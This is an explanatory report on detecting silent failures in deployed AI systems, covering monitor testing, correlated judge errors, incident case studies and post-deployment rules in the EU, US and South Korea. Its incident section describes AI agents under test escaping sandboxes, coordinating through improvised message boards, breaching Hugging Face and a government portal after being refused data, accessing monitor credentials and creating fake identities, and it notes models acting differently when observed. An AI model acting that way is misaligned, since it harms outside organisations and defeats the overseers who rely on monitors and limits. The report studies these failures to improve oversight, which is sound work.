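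The condition's status is unresolved for the hours in which the heartbeat failed. Lupo and colleagues build this rule into software that assesses whether an AI code checker is fit to approve changes to a program. If required evidence is missing or comes from a different model, the result is "INCONCLUSIVE", and the organisation's policy determines whether the change is blocked. Their experiment found that the software updates its verdict in about a millisecond, but it did not test whether the verdicts are right.

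### Seeded violations

To measure sensitivity, the shop can plant violations and count how many the monitor catches. It might copy real cases and change one detail in each, so that a permitted refund on day 12 becomes a forbidden one on day 45. If the monitor catches all of 60 planted violations, the same calculation as for clean cases gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity of 0.05^(1/60), or about 95%. If it misses 3, the bound drops to about 88%.

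The bound applies only to violations like those planted. If the 60 include 12 examples of each of five kinds, the lower bound for any one kind is only 78%. If the shop plants no wrongful refusals, it learns nothing about how well the monitor catches them.

Planted violations are often too easy to catch. Suppose the judge catches 95% of them but only 60% of real ones. Using 95% in the correction gives an estimated violation rate of about 1.1%, when the true rate is 1.7%. The shop can make planted violations more realistic by basing them on real ones that the judge missed and that an appeal or a bank dispute later revealed.

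Engineers should insert the seeds at the start of the chain. If they feed them directly to the judge, it may catch all 60 even if the program that supplies its real cases is broken. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are seeds, and the shop has to remove the seeds from its statistics. In a month with 10,000 cases, leaving in 60 seeds would add 0.6 percentage points to the violation rate.

A good test of a monitor continues until someone has acted on the alarm. Srivastava divides the chance of stopping a failure into three parts: that the monitor detects it, that someone then intervenes in time, and that the intervention works. If these chances are 95%, 50% and 90%, only 43% of failures are stopped, even though the monitor detects nearly all of them. He also treats an overloaded review team as a reason to escalate, because alarms can't prevent failures if nobody reads them.

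### Blind human re-review

Seeds can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. To find those, a second person has to review some of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the judge's flag, because someone who knows that a colleague has passed a case may look less carefully.

How often two reviewers agree is a poor measure of how well they find violations. If 1% of cases break the rules, a careful reviewer and one who passes everything will agree 99% of the time. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people label 80 conversations independently. The two agreed on 90% of the conversations, but one found 15 defects and the other found 9, with only 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one person had caught a real defect that the other had missed. Human review is a better standard than the automated judge, but it also misses violations.

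Measuring sensitivity by re-review takes a lot of reviewer time because real violations are rare. At a violation rate of 1%, reviewers would have to spend around 1,000 hours reading about 6,000 random cases to find 60 violations. The shop can therefore use seeds to measure sensitivity and a smaller re-review to look for unexpected failures.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a regular check of this kind on a judge in commercial use. Each week, people relabel about 300 items, including some that the judge approved. The judge's score must be no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. This limit allows for disagreement among raters, but it sets a low standard if they are careless.

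When the judge's scores change, the shop also needs to know whether the agent or the judge is responsible. Li's method has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of old cases with human labels. The agent can't affect these cases, so if their scores change, the judge must have changed. With 200 such cases and one rescored for every five live ones, the method detected the new Gemini version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. A common alternative, which tests a moving average after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs in which nothing had changed.

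Rescoring too few old cases can lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li used 50 old cases, rescored one of them for every twenty live cases, and made the judge much harsher, the method wrongly identified the product as the problem in at least 48 of 60 runs on each dataset. The old cases also can't show that the judge does badly on new products, so the shop still needs fresh labels. If the shop shortens its return period, it has to relabel the old cases under the new rule.

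### How long can a broken monitor go unnoticed?

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems have a similar problem. A valve that should close in an emergency may rust open, and nobody will notice until one happens. *Functional safety*, the branch of engineering that deals with such systems, uses two measures that also suit monitors.

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of the monitor's dangerous failures that its automatic self-checks detect. The word "coverage" alone refers to a share of the agent's activity. A *proof test* is a periodic full test to find the failures that the self-checks miss, and the *proof-test interval* is the time between these tests. For the shop, heartbeats are the self-checks, and a round of seeded violations is the proof test.

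Suppose failures that escape the self-checks occur at a rate λ, and the interval between proof tests is T. A failure is equally likely to start at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. The average share of time during which the monitor is broken and nobody knows is therefore about

λ × T / 2

This approximation works when λ × T is small and someone repairs the monitor promptly. The table assumes the shop's monitor breaks twice a year.

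| Failures that heartbeats catch | Seeded tests | Share of time broken unnoticed | Days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Monthly | 8.3% | 30 |
| None | Weekly | 1.9% | 7 |
| 75% | Monthly | 2.1% | 8 |
| 75% | Weekly | 0.5% | 2 |

If the monitor is tested monthly and has no heartbeat, the agent handles about 10,000 cases a year while the monitor is broken. Adding a heartbeat that catches three quarters of the monitor's failures reduces that number about as much as testing four times as often, and is probably cheaper because it runs automatically.

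These figures are averages, and a failure just after a monthly test can last the whole month. The formula also assumes that failures occur at a steady rate. That may be true of a rusting valve, but software often breaks when someone changes it, so the shop should also run the seeded test after every update to the judge, the log or the payment tool. The formula further assumes that the proof test finds every remaining failure. If the judge has stopped recognising wrongful refusals and the seeded cases include none, even frequent tests will miss the failure, and it can last for years.

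### Failures that the monitor shares with the agent

Two checks protect the shop much less if they fail on the same cases. Suppose the judge misses 10% of violations and human reviewers miss 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 2%. If nobody knows how their mistakes are related, Srivastava's bounds show only that both miss between 0% and 10%. The figure is 10% if the reviewers miss every violation the judge misses, for example because both rely on the same outdated policy.

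Automated judges do tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their errors. They used five small models, each with two different prompts, as ten judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is about

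n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, so a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than ten independent votes would be.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges with that correlation are each wrong in 8% of cases, both are wrong in about 5%, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, whether two models came from the same developer made almost no difference. Adding weaker models to the panel made its errors more independent, but on one of the two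 datasets the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strong models alone.

A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial decision models and found that errors were correlated between the two types too. None of these studies involved refunds, so the shop would have to measure the overlap in errors on its own cases.

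The overlap is greatest when the agent checks itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as a change to a program or an email containing confidential documents. Models often rated an action as safer when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one experiment, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action, so a test with ready-made examples can make a self-checking agent look more reliable than it is. The shop should send each finished case to a judge in a new conversation instead of asking the agent at the end of the chat whether its refund was correct.

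A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning also depends on the agent for its evidence. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being observed.

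The shop can reduce shared failures by including checks that don't use a language model, such as using a program to compare refund and delivery dates, or checking the bank's payment records. These checks can't determine whether a scratched kettle counts as faulty, but a customer's clever argument can't change their result. They can still repeat the agent's mistake if both take the delivery date from the same faulty database, so the shop should occasionally compare that date with the courier's records.

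## What happened when deployed systems failed without an alarm?

The refund shop's failures are invented, but companies, courts and researchers have documented real ones. In several cases from 2026, the agents that failed were still in training or testing. They had no customers, but they could reach other people's computers, so their failures harmed outsiders much as a released product's would.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

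On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. But the agents reached the internet, exchanged messages, and searched other companies' systems for answers to their test questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

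People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem since May:

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders of July's security response didn't learn of the board's existence |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
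| 4–5 July | An internal software store crashed under the agents' activity | The security team repaired and rebuilt it, and testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began to stop the tests, and traced the intrusion to its agents the next day |

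The June alert worked, but the people who received it judged that they didn't need to stop anything. The July repair removed some of the evidence, because the message board was stored on the service that the security team rebuilt. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its own role nine days after the break-in, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

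The main missing evidence was the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI monitors this reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but did not monitor it in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That estimate may be too optimistic. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the estimate used the improved monitor, OpenAI tested it on the failure that prompted the improvements, and it might do worse on a new one. The estimate also covers only the alert, and an alert that staff received on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, did not prevent it.

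An earlier warning sign was also available and would have taken less effort to find. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that couldn't solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. OpenAI could have identified these tasks from its past results and watched the agents working on them more closely.

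Afterwards, OpenAI extended its monitoring of written reasoning to all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. Dangerous actions now trigger an automatic alert to researchers and security engineers. Staff let the June test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

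Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. If an agent could use such credentials to switch off a sensor, a lack of alerts from that sensor would not show that nothing was wrong, so a monitored system needs to be kept from accessing its monitor's credentials.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate independently. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. All the earlier warnings fall outside that week, so only OpenAI has explained why people didn't act on them. OpenAI says it has since clarified who must respond to a warning and who may stop a test.

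### The Medicare portal

In mid-June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent asked for certain data and was refused. It then entered an old portal of Services Australia, the government's social services agency, and copied internal files and unpublished statistics about Medicare, the public health system. The statistics were totals, and the government believes the agent did not access personal data.

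OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, about eight weeks later, while reviewing what its models had done in training. Because the review looked back at past activity, a record of the access had presumably existed since June. It seems that either nobody had read the record or nobody had recognised what it showed.

OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the government. On 10 September it emailed a general address where researchers report security flaws, which staff reportedly check once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays in Canberra too. A better monitor could have shortened the eight weeks but not the 30 days, because OpenAI already knew.

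In October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet unexpectedly. He credited this monitoring with a faster warning about another intrusion, into a crime statistics database in New South Wales, which OpenAI reported to the state within 48 hours. That is much faster than 30 days, but it is one case, and OpenAI chose to cite it. The Australian government now plans to require companies to report such incidents.

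A search of old records can also find nothing. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same committee that after the Hugging Face intrusion his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. How reassuring that is depends on what the records covered and how well the search recognises intrusions, which Anthropic could test by planting example cases in the records.

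Sometimes the record of what AI systems did is on someone else's website. In September, Fortune (2026) described a public German-language wiki where AI agents had been leaving messages for each other. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. The activity later stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The outside researchers who investigated the wiki concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. The timing supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it.

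### Why systems under test were less closely observed

OpenAI's customers use its models with instructions, automatic reviews and filters that reduce harmful behaviour. The company left these out of its cybersecurity tests to learn what the models could do without them. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product made its model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems. In the terms used for the refund agent, the model under test and the model in ChatGPT belonged to different configured systems, and evidence about one was a poor guide to the other.

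Measuring a model's full abilities is a good reason to remove safeguards that make it refuse, but not to remove monitoring, because a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning doesn't prevent it from completing the task. OpenAI had relied on the sandbox instead of monitoring. It had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents escaped through weaknesses that nobody knew about, and the monitor that could have revealed the escape was not running.

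Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems in pre-release tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The public, at least, therefore learned of the earliest test more than three months after it took place.

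Independent testers had the same problem. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents took unauthorised actions while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One agent created fake online identities, and some of the activity was directed at real people. The institute disclosed the incidents itself.

A shop could make the same mistake on a small scale. Suppose its engineers test a new version of the refund agent with the $100 approval rule switched off to save time. If the test environment is connected to the real payment server, the new version can pay out real money before anyone has approved it. The shop should therefore decide what to monitor based on what a system can affect, not whether it has been released.

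Deployed systems also take actions that nobody approved. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. A monitor that checked only whether the assistant had completed its task would have recorded a success.

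### Quality faults that the evaluations missed

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this fault and two others that followed on 25 and 26 August. One of them occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Users complained in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It corrected the routing on 4 September, but the correction didn't reach every cloud platform until 18 September.

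Anthropic's evaluations had not shown the problem, perhaps partly because the routing fault at first affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if it had ruined all of those answers, the average score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. If a model answers about 80% of questions correctly, its score on 500 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a fall that small would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes the effect on scores even smaller.

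The fault also affected people unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a message had gone to the wrong type of server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users had serious problems while others saw none, so their complaints seemed to contradict each other. If Anthropic had compared answers by type of server, it would have found the bad ones concentrated in one group, even if they were a small share of the total.

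One of the other faults was hard to reproduce even after engineers knew about it. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when they turned on debugging tools. A workaround had hidden the fault from December 2024 until Anthropic removed it, believing the underlying problem was solved. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not reported.

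Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters, a fault that any reader would notice. The missing test was easy to build once somebody had thought of it.

Customers noticed a different set of faults the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

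- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code thinks by default, so that users would wait less. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, a change that should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, began to delete it at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repeated itself until Anthropic corrected the error on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write shorter messages. Four days later it removed the instruction, because a broader set of evaluations had shown a 3% drop in one of them.

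The first change was a deliberate choice that many users disliked, and the second was an error. At first, neither the evaluations nor the company's own use of the product reproduced the problems. Anthropic's staff often used a different version from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the deletion error in most of their sessions. The error also occurred only in conversations left idle for over an hour, which an ordinary test is unlikely to include.

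The third change, an instruction only two sentences long, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Adding it created a new configured system, but the original evaluations weren't broad enough to reveal the difference. Anthropic now tests every change to the product's instructions on a broader set of evaluations, and wants more of its staff to use exactly the version customers have.

In 2025 Anthropic promised to monitor the servers that run the model. The faults of 2026 were in the software and instructions around the model, so they don't show that those promises failed. The company says it could immediately confirm that the servers were working properly. The better monitoring may have helped it do so, although it doesn't explain in its account how it checked.

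Anthropic also gave the faulty code from March to two automated reviewers. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is hopeful, but one known error is too little evidence to estimate how many unknown ones the newer model would catch.

### Failures that customers, hospitals and schools recorded

In 2025, Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a company's file without adding the usual entry to the audit log. He reported this to Microsoft in July, and Microsoft fixed it in August. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem a year earlier. The log would have looked normal to a customer, because a missing entry leaves no visible gap. The fix applies only to new activity, so a company investigating a leak from early 2025 still can't use the log to show that nobody read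 a file through Copilot.

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, revealed that Waymo's driverless taxis were illegally passing buses while children got on or off. By late November 2025, the school district had counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall in December, but the district kept recording violations after the update, which showed that the first repair was incomplete. The bus cameras provided a check independent of Waymo's cars, which have their own cameras but may not detect the error when they misjudge a stopped bus.

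Epic's sepsis model is an older example. In the outside check mentioned earlier, published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers compared the model's warnings with what had happened in about 38,000 hospital stays. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital could therefore have received many alerts every day without any sign that the model was missing most sepsis cases, even though the hospital's records already contained the diagnoses needed to measure this. Epic later changed the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

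Air Canada's case most resembles that of the refund agent. The airline's customer-service chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. As Bajaj points out, no part of the system compared the chatbot's answers with the current policy. The answer favored the passenger, so he had no reason to complain when he read it. He could discover the mistake only when the airline refused to pay.

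### Who found the failures, and what was missing?

| Case | Time until someone found it | Who found it first | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | At most 5 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI | Hugging Face | A monitor on the tests, and action on earlier warnings |
| Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | OpenAI | A timely reading of existing records |
| Claude's routing fault | About 3 weeks | Users | Sensitive tests on the live servers |
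| Claude Code's deletion error | About 2 weeks | Users | Tests of the public version after a long pause |
| Copilot's audit log | Unknown, and another year until the repair | An outside researcher | The record itself |
| Waymo's cars and school buses | Weeks to months | Outsiders, with the buses' cameras | Recognition of the violation by the company |
| Epic's sepsis model | Probably years | Hospital researchers | A comparison of warnings with diagnoses |

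In six of these seven cases, someone outside the company found the failure first. The exception was the Medicare portal, where OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the failure. Outsiders found so many of these failures partly because of how cases become public. Companies seldom publish a report when their own monitoring catches a fault and an engineer fixes it quickly.

A missing monitor and an unread record need different remedies. Claude's routing fault called for better tests, and Copilot's log needed new entries. The Medicare records already existed, so OpenAI needed a person or program to read them in June. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI needed both kinds of remedy, because more monitoring would have produced more alerts, but the company had already dismissed one.

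Most of the cases left some record at the time, such as a transcript, a complaint, a diagnosis or a video. This does not show that most failures leave a record, because nobody can write a detailed account of a failure that left no evidence. Such failures would be missing from the table even if they were common.

The times in the table are also hard to compare. The three weeks for Claude's routing fault run from the first misdirected request to the start of the investigation, although users had been complaining for much of that time. If the Hugging Face case started on 12 May, with the first message that one agent left for others, OpenAI took ten weeks to understand it instead of nine days. An organisation that reports its detection delay should say which events mark the start and end of that period.

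### How common are silent failures?

Bajaj compiled 50 failures of AI systems. She invented 14 as composites of typical company problems and took the other 36 from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and news reports. She classed 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) as *silent*, meaning that no monitor raised an alert and people found the failure through an audit, a complaint or a manual review.

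| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Links between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation and monitoring | 5 | 5 |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Servers and other infrastructure | 4 | 0 |

The pattern is plausible because ordinary software monitoring detects a server crash within minutes or hours but can't detect a fake legal citation. However, Bajaj defines every failure of evaluation and monitoring as silent, so those five cases aren't evidence for the pattern. Without them, 14 of 31 failures (45%) were silent.

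Her classification has other problems. She defines a silent failure as one that people discover weeks or months later. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures are silent, so the median time to detection for the 13 should be at least weeks, but she gives it as 72 hours. Either some detection times are missing, or she applied the label to failures that people found within days. She also includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose false figures led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people, although it was ordinary software and not AI in the usual sense.

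Bajaj classified all the incidents herself. An engineer at Meta independently classified 20 of them and agreed with her every time. But he judged only the type of failure, not whether it was silent, so nobody else has checked the 53% figure. Bajaj discloses that he also wrote a paper the study cites as related work. His answers may well be right, but agreement from someone with no connection to the research would have been better evidence.

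Even if every case were classified correctly, 36 cases would give only a rough estimate. If they were a random sample of all failures, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 68%, but they aren't, and the interval doesn't account for that.

Suppose only 10% of all failures are silent, but these are ten times as likely as other failures to end up in a court document or a newspaper, because they last longer and do more harm. Of 1,000 failures, 100 would be silent. If half of those became public, along with 5% of the other 900, the public record would contain 50 silent failures and 45 others. Silent failures would then make up 53% of the record, the same share as in Bajaj's study. The bias could also go the other way. If silent failures were half as likely as others to become public, because many are never found, the same 53% would mean that about 69% of all failures are silent.

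The public record therefore can't show how common silent failures are, and neither can the cases in this section, which were chosen because they were instructive. The cases do show that silent failures happen at companies with large monitoring budgets, and they suggest specific things to check. They can't show how often a particular system, such as the refund agent, fails unnoticed, or whether the changes companies made afterwards have reduced failures.

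To measure how common silent failures are, researchers would have to choose deployed systems at random, search each one thoroughly for failures, and count how many triggered no alert. Nobody outside the companies has the access to do this on a large scale, but a shop can measure the share for its own agent. If reviewers find 24 violations a year in their random samples and the automated judge flagged 15 of them, the other 9, or about 38%, were silent. Unlike the 53%, this estimate would apply to the shop's own system, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

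## What do laws and official guidance require after deployment?

Some laws require organisations to actively look for failures in their own systems, but most of these laws cover only certain uses. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI in products such as medical devices and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, marking exams and scoring credit.

Deciding refunds isn't on the list, so these rules don't require the shop to monitor its refund agent. A second agent that decided which customers may pay in instalments would probably be high-risk if it assessed people's creditworthiness. If the shop built and used that agent, it would be both the *provider* (whoever develops a system or puts their name on it) and the *deployer* (whoever uses it).

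The table compares six sets of rules.

| Rules | Who collects evidence | About what | What triggers action | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, with data from deployers | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | A risk, a breach or a serious incident | The provider can't demonstrate compliance and may face a fine |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Developers that signed it | Whether large-scale risks are still acceptable | New evidence of risk, or a serious incident | The EU's AI Office can demand information |
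| US medical devices | The manufacturer | Safety, and the effect of each planned change | A failed test, a death or a serious injury | The change may need a new review |
| US banking guidance | The bank | Whether a model performs as expected | Results outside the bank's own thresholds | No criticism for ignoring the guidance itself |
| US federal agencies | The agency | Performance and harmful effects of "high-impact" AI | Inadequate performance | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
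| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of very large models | Risks and safety incidents | A safety incident | The government can investigate and order a correction |

### Logs, monitoring and incident reports in the EU

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

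The provider has the wider duty under Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, human oversight and logging. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

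Providers have to get much of this data from deployers, but police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data. So the provider of a tool that helps detectives assess evidence may have the least data on cases where an error could send someone to prison.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines:

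| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first, but it must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A similar rule would have been useful when OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service that held its agents' message board.

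However, these reporting deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors badly has longer to report than one that finds the failure at once. In the Australian Medicare portal case, a 15-day limit would have halved OpenAI's 30-day delay in telling the government, but it wouldn't have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed, a delay that only the duty to monitor addresses.

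The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes early detection and accountability as purposes of reporting. The Commission published the draft guidance in September 2025, after the AI Act's August deadline. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the draft clarifies what makes an incident "serious". For example, wrongly refusing one customer an instalment plan may be a minor mistake, while a pattern of refusing customers from one ethnic group could breach fundamental rights. A provider that reviews cases one at a time could miss the pattern.

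### When the EU duties start

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties. For the listed uses, such as credit scoring, Articles 12 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The Omnibus didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73 in the same way, and their status is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that providers must check under Article 72 don't apply yet. The Omnibus also exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly after the new start date. These provisions suggest that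 the two articles have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

The exemption for older systems could last much longer than the delay. If the shop launches its instalment agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the duties may never apply to it. The agent can still get worse without any change in design, for example if a recession changes who applies for credit. Systems intended for public authorities have a firm deadline of 2 August 2030.

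It may also be hard to decide whether a supplier's new model changes the design enough to end the exemption. The Commission plans guidelines on "substantial modification", a related term for changes that require a new assessment, according to its list on IPEX, a document-sharing platform for parliaments in the EU.

The Omnibus also changed the rules for the plan on which providers must base their monitoring. Originally, the Commission had to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties begin, to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The European Union argues that this lets each provider adapt its monitoring to its own organisation. But regulators will find it harder to compare providers. If one lender counts errors per application and another per customer, the same error rate can reflect different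 levels of performance.

### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude because a single model can support thousands of products. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these rules. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models.

Signatories agree to gather evidence after release about whether a model's large-scale risks are still acceptable. They can use reports from users, rewards for people who find faults, and studies by outside researchers. They must also give some independent evaluators free access. If the evidence undermines their earlier assessment, they must update it.

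Developers must also report serious incidents and follow up after their early report. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists updates every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, a final report within 60 days of the resolution, and at least five years of record-keeping.

These duties concern the model, so meeting them doesn't show whether a shop's agent works. For example, a developer may have good evidence that its model doesn't help people build weapons, but not know that the model misreads one shop's credit policy.

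### The United States and South Korea

The US has no general law like the AI Act, so duties depend on the sector. For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what result the new version must achieve. If a new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new review.

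Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed test. If it finds only 90%, the company can't release it under the plan. The regulator has agreed in advance which changes are acceptable and what evidence each one needs, so the plan partly solves the problem of a deployed system's configuration differing from the approved one.

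But such a plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to the software, not changes in patients or hospitals. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but the request created no new duties. Manufacturers must still report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, but a hospital may not realise that a missed stroke was due to the software.

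The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. If the results fall outside the bank's thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. This applies to a supplier's model too, even if the supplier won't reveal its code.

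The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) from the OCC, another US bank regulator, calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a complex statistical model that predicts loan defaults, but not an agent that talks to borrowers and changes their repayment plans. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools, but an opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), criticizes leaving banks to work out the details themselves.

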